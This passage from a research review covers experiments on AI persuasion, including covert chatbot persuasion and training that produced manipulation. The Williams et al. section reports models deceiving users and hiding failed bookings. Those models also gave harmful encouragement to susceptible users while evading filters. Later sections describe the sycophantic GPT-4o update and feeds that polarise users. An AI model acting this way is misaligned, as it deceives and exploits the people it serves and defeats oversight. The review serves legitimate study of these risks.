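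When the algorithm chose adverts using a single characteristic, such as party, they were 70% more effective than the best single advert. Adding more characteristics, up to four in total, such as ideology, age and moral values, brought no further benefit. The advantage of targeting varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. In MIT News' *Study*, David Rand, one of the researchers, says that targeting is often a good idea but "it's clearly not mind control".

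The gains of 70% and 5% come from experiments that compared different things. A video can't respond to the viewer, so the only way to fit the message to the person is to choose the right video, whereas a chatbot can learn much of what it needs during the conversation. Tappin and colleagues' result also suggests that the differences that matter in political advertising divide people into a few large blocks. One bit of information, such as which of two parties somebody supports, may capture most of what a campaign can use.

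### Experiments that favour personalisation

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT and GPT-3 write messages for particular kinds of people. One iPhone advert addressed enthusiastic extraverts and another quiet introverts. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, people tended to prefer messages that matched their own psychology. In a sample of 471, matching worked for extraversion, openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI model had fitted the adverts to different personalities made no significant difference. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, likewise found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political adverts fitted to personality.

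The iPhone experiments compared each advert with one for the opposite personality, which is easy to beat. In the meat-tax example, the right message beats the wrong one by 5 points but beats the leaflet for everyone by only 2. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* shows how much the comparison matters. Its simulation of 100,000 people counted them as persuaded if they merely rated the advert as persuasive. Replacing a typical mismatch between advert and personality with a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people, while replacing the worst mismatch persuaded 11,405 more.

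Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, did measure changes of opinion. They had 900 people debate political and social questions for about ten minutes against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent who lacked this information, GPT-4 with the information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%. This is the source of a widely quoted figure, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

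1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 64.4%

In other words, whenever the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time.

The effect of personal data is the difference between GPT-4's results with the six facts and without them. The researchers first reported that this difference was statistically significant too. In September 2026, they withdrew that claim because of a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether personalisation helped GPT-4.

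Other experiments found no clear benefit from fitting messages to the individual. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 fitted to people's politics and demographics did no better than its best general message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports a similar result. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written adverts fitted to personality did only as well as human-written ones, while those built on general appeals such as authority and scarcity won 59.1% of comparisons. The adverts with general appeals also used images, so the type of appeal may not explain the whole difference.

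### Donations and heartbeats

Two studies from 2026 go beyond stated opinions and survey data. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked Americans to divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading a short post for each charity. Some posts were general, and others addressed one of 24 groups, such as older, religious, right-leaning men. The researchers deliberately showed some of the targeted posts to people outside the group addressed.

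In the first of two experiments, posts fitted to the wrong group did worse, so personal data can hurt a persuader who misreads it. Posts fitted to the right group brought no reliable gain in that experiment but did help in the second. Only ten cents was at stake, and the posts competed for it, so a fitted post may have gained partly at the expense of other charities.

Personalisation can also use signals that people do not know they are giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to adapt its tone. In those conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a 7-point scale than in the other half. They moved towards it in 53% of those conversations, compared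 with 26% of the others.

On a 100-point scale, this would be nearly 10 points, more than twenty times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from personal data. But the sample was so small that the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 18 points. It is also unclear whether the signals caused the gain. The instruction to adapt came only with the signals, and in those conversations the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could be persuasive regardless of the listener's heartbeat. An experiment could test whether the signals mattered by giving the chatbot another person's heartbeat data.

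### Why the results differ

Chance probably explains a good deal. Suppose that people's final ratings differ by about 15 points, on a 100-point scale, from what their first ratings would predict. A comparison between two groups of 150, roughly the size of the groups in the GPT-4 debates, would then need a difference of at least 3.4 points to be statistically significant, which is about eight times the 0.43-point gain in the *Science* study. Detecting a gain of 0.43 reliably would take about 19,000 people per group. If the true gain is that small, most small experiments will find no significant gain, and those that do will greatly overstate it.

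Message length may also matter. A short advert has room for only the heart disease or the calf, whereas a nine-minute conversation can cover both, so knowing which one the listener cares about is less useful there. In the debates, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the chatbot in the heart-rate study was also limited to two. The models in the *Science* study could write far more. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also attributes AI's advantage over expert persuaders to the quantity of information it can produce. But length can't be the whole explanation, because some of the experiments that found no benefit also used single written messages.

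### What months of personal history might add

These experiments used little personal data. The *Science* study used an opinion, a short explanation and nine further items, while a person's regular AI assistant may have read years of their messages. None of the experiments described here gave a persuader months of somebody's history, so their small gains do not show how much such a history would help. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for systematic tests of personalisation and for studies that follow persuasion over time in real settings.

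More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since Tappin and colleagues gained nothing by going from one characteristic to several. A long history is different because it can record how a person responded to earlier attempts. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for persuading the same user in recurring conversations over several years. The system keeps separate memories of what the two have discussed, how trusting and receptive the user currently is, which strategies have worked, and how the user makes concessions. The design is a plausible guess about what matters in long relationships, but it does not show how much difference these memories make with real people.

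A rough calculation shows when such records would be useful. Take one health-minded man who responds to the leaflet by 8 points and to the photograph by 2, and suppose that his mood and other distractions shift each response by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. After *n* attempts with each message, the standard error of the estimated difference is

10 × √(2/n)

To get this down to 3 points, half the true difference, a system needs about 22 attempts with each message. At one message a day, that takes six weeks. If the two messages differed by only 1 point, the system would need 800 attempts with each, which would take more than four years. This assumes that he responds to the calf the same way the twenty-second time as the first, which is optimistic. But a system could save time by starting with what worked on similar people.

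Months of history would therefore help most where people differ greatly in what persuades them, which may not be the case for political opinions. The arguments for a housing policy are much the same for everybody, and few people have strong private reasons to resist them. The considerations that might lead someone to take out a loan, leave a partner or betray an employer vary far more from person to person. The participants were also paid volunteers. Weighting them to resemble the British population by age, sex and education did not change the main results of the *Science* study, but weighting cannot correct for the differences between a conversation about policy and an attempt at blackmail.

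Personal data can also help a system choose whom to approach, as chatbots trained on simulated users have learned to do. If a system wants to recruit one engineer out of a thousand, knowing which engineer is in debt may help far more than personalising its appeal to make it 5% more persuasive. That engineer may have told an AI assistant about the debt months earlier.

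## How strong AI persuasion is in experiments and in ordinary use

An AI assistant that knows which engineer is in debt still has to persuade that engineer to do something. Two large studies from 2026 tested AI persuasion on an easier task, changing people's opinions about policy. In one, AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In the other, a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing about a policy and hardly changed anyone's mind. Both results are probably right, because the first study measured how a persuasive conversation affects people who have one, while the second study's result also depended on how often such conversations arise and how long their effects last.

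### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, an AI system or a human persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI systems were mostly leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

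The researchers sought out people who might win. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited the best to compete, and 87 of those invited took part. The elite debaters chose the ten issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

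| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, against an AI average of 13.9. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The AI rate would be impressive for a campaign, but somebody who needed to convert one particular opponent would still fail about half the time.

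Human diversity did little to reduce AI's lead. The researchers divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, producing 49 overlapping groups. AI reliably beat the human persuaders in 45 of them, by between 3.3 and 9.0 points. Its lead in the other four was not statistically significant, possibly only because those groups were small. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue.

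This result compares AI with human persuaders, so AI might have a lead even in a group that nobody could persuade very much. Like Coppock's finding about parties, it describes groups rather than individuals.

### Speed and quantity

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But they became only 1 point more persuasive, a gain small enough to be due to chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

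Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed worked much better, reducing its lead over the coached debaters to zero. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants' suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the persuader's writing was false.

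Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from delivering more information. That probably explains a large part of the advantage, but the limit on speed and length changed other things too. Short, slow messages leave a listener more time to think of objections. They also made the AI seem more human, which could itself affect how persuasive it was. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone discussed a question of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with an AI system, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. An instant reply of 294 words may have made people easier to persuade in a similar way, by showing them that they were talking to an AI.

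Part of the AI's lead may also exist because the conversations were typed. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, a debater could make several times as many claims, while an AI system could speak only as fast as its listener could follow. The experiment further slowed the human persuaders by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

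### Donations, and what was left months later

The fourth experiment measured how much people gave to charity. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

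The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026. For a typical participant in the opinion experiments, this was ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

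Most of the fading probably happens early. In the 2025 *Science* study, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In this study, about 15% remained after ten months, though the two studies used different models and issues.

A single conversation of this kind therefore falls far short of mastering someone's preferences. An effect of 1.9 points after ten months is evidence that some of the change lasted, since inattention or politeness towards the researchers would hardly persist that long, but it is a very small change in what people think. Fading doesn't protect people, however, when a persuader needs them to act only once. Save the Children keeps a donation even if the donor's enthusiasm is gone by spring, and a guard persuaded to open a door would still have opened it if he later changed his mind.

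### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these participants had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla instead studied what a persuasive chatbot could do when people used it for their own purposes. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built a chatbot with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent about four weeks getting used to the chatbot before the experiment began.

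The researchers then assigned 3,160 of them at random to three groups. In the covert group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 did too, but also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

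Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy target for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views about it, politicians seldom discuss it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money.

Even so, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot took. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while the covert arguments shifted it by 1 point, a change that could easily be chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

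The main practical difficulty was that few conversations gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. Only about 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, and another 4.5% concerned everyday money and work. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggestions for economic conversations on the home page. This nearly doubled the share of the covert group that encountered the subject, but 40% still never did. The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to bring up other political topics, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

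### Where the rest of the effect went

People whom the chatbot never reached pull down the average, and a standard correction removes them from it. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction did nothing to anyone else, its effect on the people it reached was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations. That is twice the overall figure but still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so missed opportunities cannot be the whole explanation.

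Some of the remaining gap is due to forgetting. The open conversation took place minutes before the final questions, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues therefore looked at people who had raised a suitable subject within 24 hours of the final survey and found a corrected effect of 0.14.

| What the estimate covers | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured at once | 0.36 |
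| Covert argument, among those it reached who had an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Covert argument, among everyone it reached | 0.07 |
| Covert argument, among the whole covert group | 0.034 |

Each step down the table cuts the effect by roughly half or slightly more. The first drop is probably because the covert chatbot said less about basic income. Its sentences on the topic typically totalled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. The breakdown is approximate because few people had an opening on the last day, and those who did may differ from everyone else.

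Making covert remarks more often might not have made the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give it the most opportunities to make them. The top third later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no further.

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it less, but the researchers were paying them to use it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company would have to choose between subtle persuasion, which does very little, and forceful persuasion, which drives customers away.

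In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can get a machine that out-argues champion debaters, its influence should be visible in the world. Tadepalli finds no evidence that it is. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) likewise thinks that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard.

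Few people have persuasive conversations with AI, which would explain much of the lack of observed effects outside experiments. Suppose that a conversation wins over 20 of every 100 people who have it, and that a campaign gets 2% of voters to have one. The campaign gains 0.4 percentage points, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. The lack of observed effects is therefore good evidence against enormous effects, but fairly weak evidence against effects that could decide a close election.

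### Other topics and other objectives

The covert experiment tested one opinion and one cautious instruction. Velez and colleagues expect the effect to be even smaller on a polarised issue. It might be much larger on subjects that people choose to raise with chatbots.

An earlier test on the same platform supports this. For about a week, half of the participants had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half had one that gave a balanced account. Both groups were paid to discuss the subject. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after about nine weeks it was no longer detectable. The chatbot could therefore persuade people without disclosing its instruction once the topic had come up.

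People come to a shopping assistant asking what to buy, so it can try to influence their choice almost from the start. In a book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored title when a chatbot merely listed those titles first, with neutral descriptions. This was not reliably more than with a search page. When the chatbot was told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so, 40.7% chose a sponsored title, and only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias. When it persuaded without concealment, 61.2% did. Measured against the 20% expected by chance, concealment removed about half of the effect, but the remaining effect was still large.

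In conversations where people chose a sponsored book, the chatbot tended to have run down the alternatives by adding warnings about them or describing them flatly. It praised the sponsored books lavishly in nearly all conversations, so praise did not distinguish the successful conversations from the rest. An auditor who looked only for exaggerated praise could therefore miss the tactic that mattered most. The experiment did not include human booksellers, so it does not show whether AI sells better than trained people.

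The basic-income experiment also provides little evidence about an optimiser with a broader objective. Its chatbot had to change one opinion that users rarely discussed. A system rewarded when its users buy something, stay longer or approve of an answer can use whatever they bring up. Because the chatbot followed a fixed instruction throughout, it also could not learn from its failures which openings worked.

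### Why earlier comparisons found no difference

Six months before Hackenburg and colleagues first released their study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* reported that language models and people were about equally persuasive. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09.

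AI's lead over the elite debaters falls outside that range. If ratings on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, a lead of 4.6 points would be 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations. Most people in the older studies were not champion debaters, so one would expect AI to have beaten them more easily.

The older studies tested weaker systems in a less favourable format. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and none of the 12 comparisons used a model more recent than Claude 3.7. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five of those messages were under 200 words. If AI's advantage comes from making dozens of claims in quick succession, a short message gives it almost no room to do so.

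The meta-analysis offers weak evidence of this. About three-quarters of the variation between its results reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. When the researchers considered model, format and subject together, they found that AI did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages. But 12 results are too few to separate so many influences, and the same calculation implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive relative to people than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

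*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives better evidence that the model matters. It reports two experiments with 19,145 people, run in August and November 2025. In the first, a chatbot conversation raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advert tested in an earlier study. Chen, Kalla and Le had run that earlier study with others and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. It supplied two of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis. Because the two studies had nearly identical settings, the newer models are the most likely reason for the new result.

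This was a much easier test for the chatbots than the one against the debaters. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, long enough for about 150 spoken words at most, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words and could respond to what people said. The experiment shows that a chatbot conversation is more persuasive than a campaign advert, but it does not compare AI with people who could also respond.

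Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructing models to rely on information did not increase persuasion overall. It made Claude somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Without that instruction, GPT-5 urged people to act unusually often, for example by signing a petition, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. This may be because chatbots suggest action to people who are already changing their minds. Still, supplying many facts is probably not the only way an AI system can persuade people.

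In October 2026, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that political texts by GPT-4 changed people's views no more than a neutral text did. Their 835 participants read single texts that the researchers had personalised, and GPT-4 was more than three years old when the paper was published. The finding is compatible with newer models having large effects in conversation.

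### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This matters because many of the things a misaligned system might want from people, such as betraying an employer, would be strongly against those people's interests. The prediction matters less for errands that anyone would run for a normal fee.

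A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim needs a request that requires people to give up something they value, and trained human persuaders who make the same request. The opinion experiments meet only the second condition, because a voter who comes to agree more with a housing policy has given nothing up, and may even be better informed. Their claim was narrower than a prediction that AI could not much outperform trained people at persuasion in general, which AI's lead over debaters and canvassers would refute.

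The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to meeting both conditions. Participants gave up real money, and the AI was more than three times as effective as the human persuaders, who were professionals working for a cause they knew well. Taken literally, this counts against the prediction. But participants could lose at most a pound, which they had just been given, and many people give to charity gladly, without feeling they have acted against their own interest. Someone who would give 21 pence to a children's charity might refuse to give £2,000, or to tell a stranger a password.

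Persuading people of falsehoods is another possible test, since false beliefs can harm those who hold them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for or against it. The systems could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against. A later correction reversed the effect, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the conspiracy. These results suggest that people are not well protected from persuasion just because a claim is false. But believing a conspiracy theory for an afternoon does little harm, and the study compared AI only with itself,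 so it did not test whether AI persuades better than a trained propagandist.

There is some reason to expect AI's lead to shrink when the stakes rise. If the lead comes mainly from supplying more facts, it should be greatest where people lack facts, as they often do about policy. An engineer who refuses a bribe usually understands the situation already. In the petition experiment, facts about the issue changed attitudes but won the fewest signatures. However, the AI in the donation experiment used a different kind of information, about what a gift would achieve, and its lead over the professionals was larger for donations than for opinions.

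The human persuaders in these experiments were also the wrong kind of expert for this question. People who talk others into ruinous decisions, such as romance fraudsters, usually spend weeks building trust, whereas the canvassers and debaters were strangers who had 15 minutes. No result described here compares AI with people like that. Even if AI were no more persuasive than they are, that would be of limited comfort, because a fraudster can work on only a few victims at a time, while a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once.

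## Whether systems trained on human responses learn to change people

Researchers told the chatbots in these experiments to change people's minds. Russell predicts in his click-through argument that systems will also influence people without being told to. For that to happen, a system's outputs must change people, the change must raise the system's score, and the training method must be able to find outputs that raise the score this way. Most simulations build in the first two conditions and test the third.

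### Simulated feeds

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a feed rewarded for correctly predicting clicks. As in Russell's argument, the feed has an incentive to make its users more predictable, but that incentive may not affect what it learns, for example because training counts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues called such an incentive hidden and asked whether a seemingly harmless change to the training could make it affect what the feed learns.

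In one test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. A selfish move earned half a point more in the current round but lowered the next round's score by a full point. Learners trained only on the current round's score learned to play selfishly. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now gave up points in the current round to gain more later, although their training still counted only the current round. Learners that happened to do this ended up with higher scores, so the outer loop copied them.

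The researchers also simulated a news feed. They assumed that people use the feed more if they like what it puts at the top, and that showing people an article always makes them more interested in similar ones, so some drift in users' interests was certain. With the outer loop, the feed became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. But among equally accurate feeds, those with the outer loop caused more drift only when accuracy was above about 60%, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit the incentive.

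Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed. A company that trains its feed only on the next click might therefore still end up with one that changes people, if it chooses between versions by their longer-term results.

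In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a feed that showed each user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. This assumption simplified an effect that other researchers had found among social-media users.

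The feed learned by trial and error to get as many clicks as it could. With left-wing users, it began with centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. Next it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, and by then they had moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they liked, since it had no way to polarise them.

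A rough calculation shows why this could increase clicks. One simulated user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. Suppose that showing eight right-wing articles was enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to the maximum of 75%. Those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 articles, all left-wing, would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

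In the simulation itself, the gain was much less impressive, because a crude alternative earned similar rewards. It showed random articles for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm arrived at the polarising strategy every time they retrained it, even though a less harmful one was nearly as good. The similar rewards also suggest that a company that knew about such a strategy could avoid it without losing much.

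Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who gradually adopt whatever tastes are convenient, given what the feed offers them. They made users with certain tastes more predictable than other users, so a feed could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes. They scored users' choices by both their tastes at the time and their original tastes.

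| Feed | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Counts long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Counts long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term feed got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but the choices it led users to make were worthless by their original tastes. The short-term feed also shifted users' tastes, though less. Penalising the long-term feed for shifting tastes reduced its engagement by about 30%.

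Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the feed would act on its incentive, and they caution that not all real settings are like this. The same goes for the other simulations. They are good evidence that ordinary training methods can discover a way of changing people that serves the training objective, if such a way exists. But the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated people change, so the simulations are not evidence that it exists for real people.

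### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers trained it to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the others. They repeated this with each new version until approval stopped rising.

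| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip, when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Make the user more likely to try it |
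| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. But only the advice setting tested whether the model would change what someone decided to do, and Williams and colleagues call its setup unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the model told people what they already wanted to hear, and in the booking setting it mostly deceived them about a fact. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training produces whatever behaviour wins approval than that it teaches models to change people's preferences.

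Most people would not thank a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received descriptions hinting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else proper advice. The result also held when these users were not described as gullible.

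### Why diversity helps the optimiser here

Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, approving of sound advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. The other users approve of sound advice 90% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time. If a model treated all users alike, it would get the most approval by giving sound advice. It could get slightly more by giving harmful encouragement to only the susceptible users.

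| Strategy | Approvals per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 214 |
| Advise everyone soundly | 888 |
| Encourage the susceptible and advise the rest soundly | 900 |

In a mixed population, the model gains by harming a few people, and its good behaviour towards everyone else makes the harm hard to see. If everyone were like the 2%, it would encourage everyone, and its developers would probably notice at once. It would gain nothing by encouraging anyone in a population made up entirely of people like the 98%. Differences between people therefore count against the critics' argument here, although they do protect the 98%.

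The strategy depends on recognising who is susceptible. In this example, the model gains 0.6 approvals for each susceptible user it identifies and loses 0.7 for each ordinary user it mistakes for one. Because ordinary users are 49 times as common, the strategy loses more approvals than it gains if the model misjudges more than about 1.7% of them, even if it identifies every susceptible user. The task was easier in the experiment because users came with a description of their character. Real users do not, but a chatbot with a record of months of conversations with someone may have equally useful information.

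Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model in training usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues expect user feedback to be riskier for this reason.

### Which safeguards failed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

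They also had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about failed bookings to a tactic that was harder to recognise. It nudged people away from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

Standard tests for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy) and for toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before the training. Finding this behaviour would require testing a model on conversations like those it was trained on, which outsiders usually cannot do.

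When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They do not treat this as proof that the model intended to manipulate anyone, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The study therefore did not test the gradual development of new tastes that Russell describes. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, however, so the main results were not limited to one model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern with a different objective. Models trained to win over simulated audiences became more deceptive,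 even when told to stay truthful.

### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released an update to the model behind it, GPT-4o, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

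OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well in automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the trial results. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

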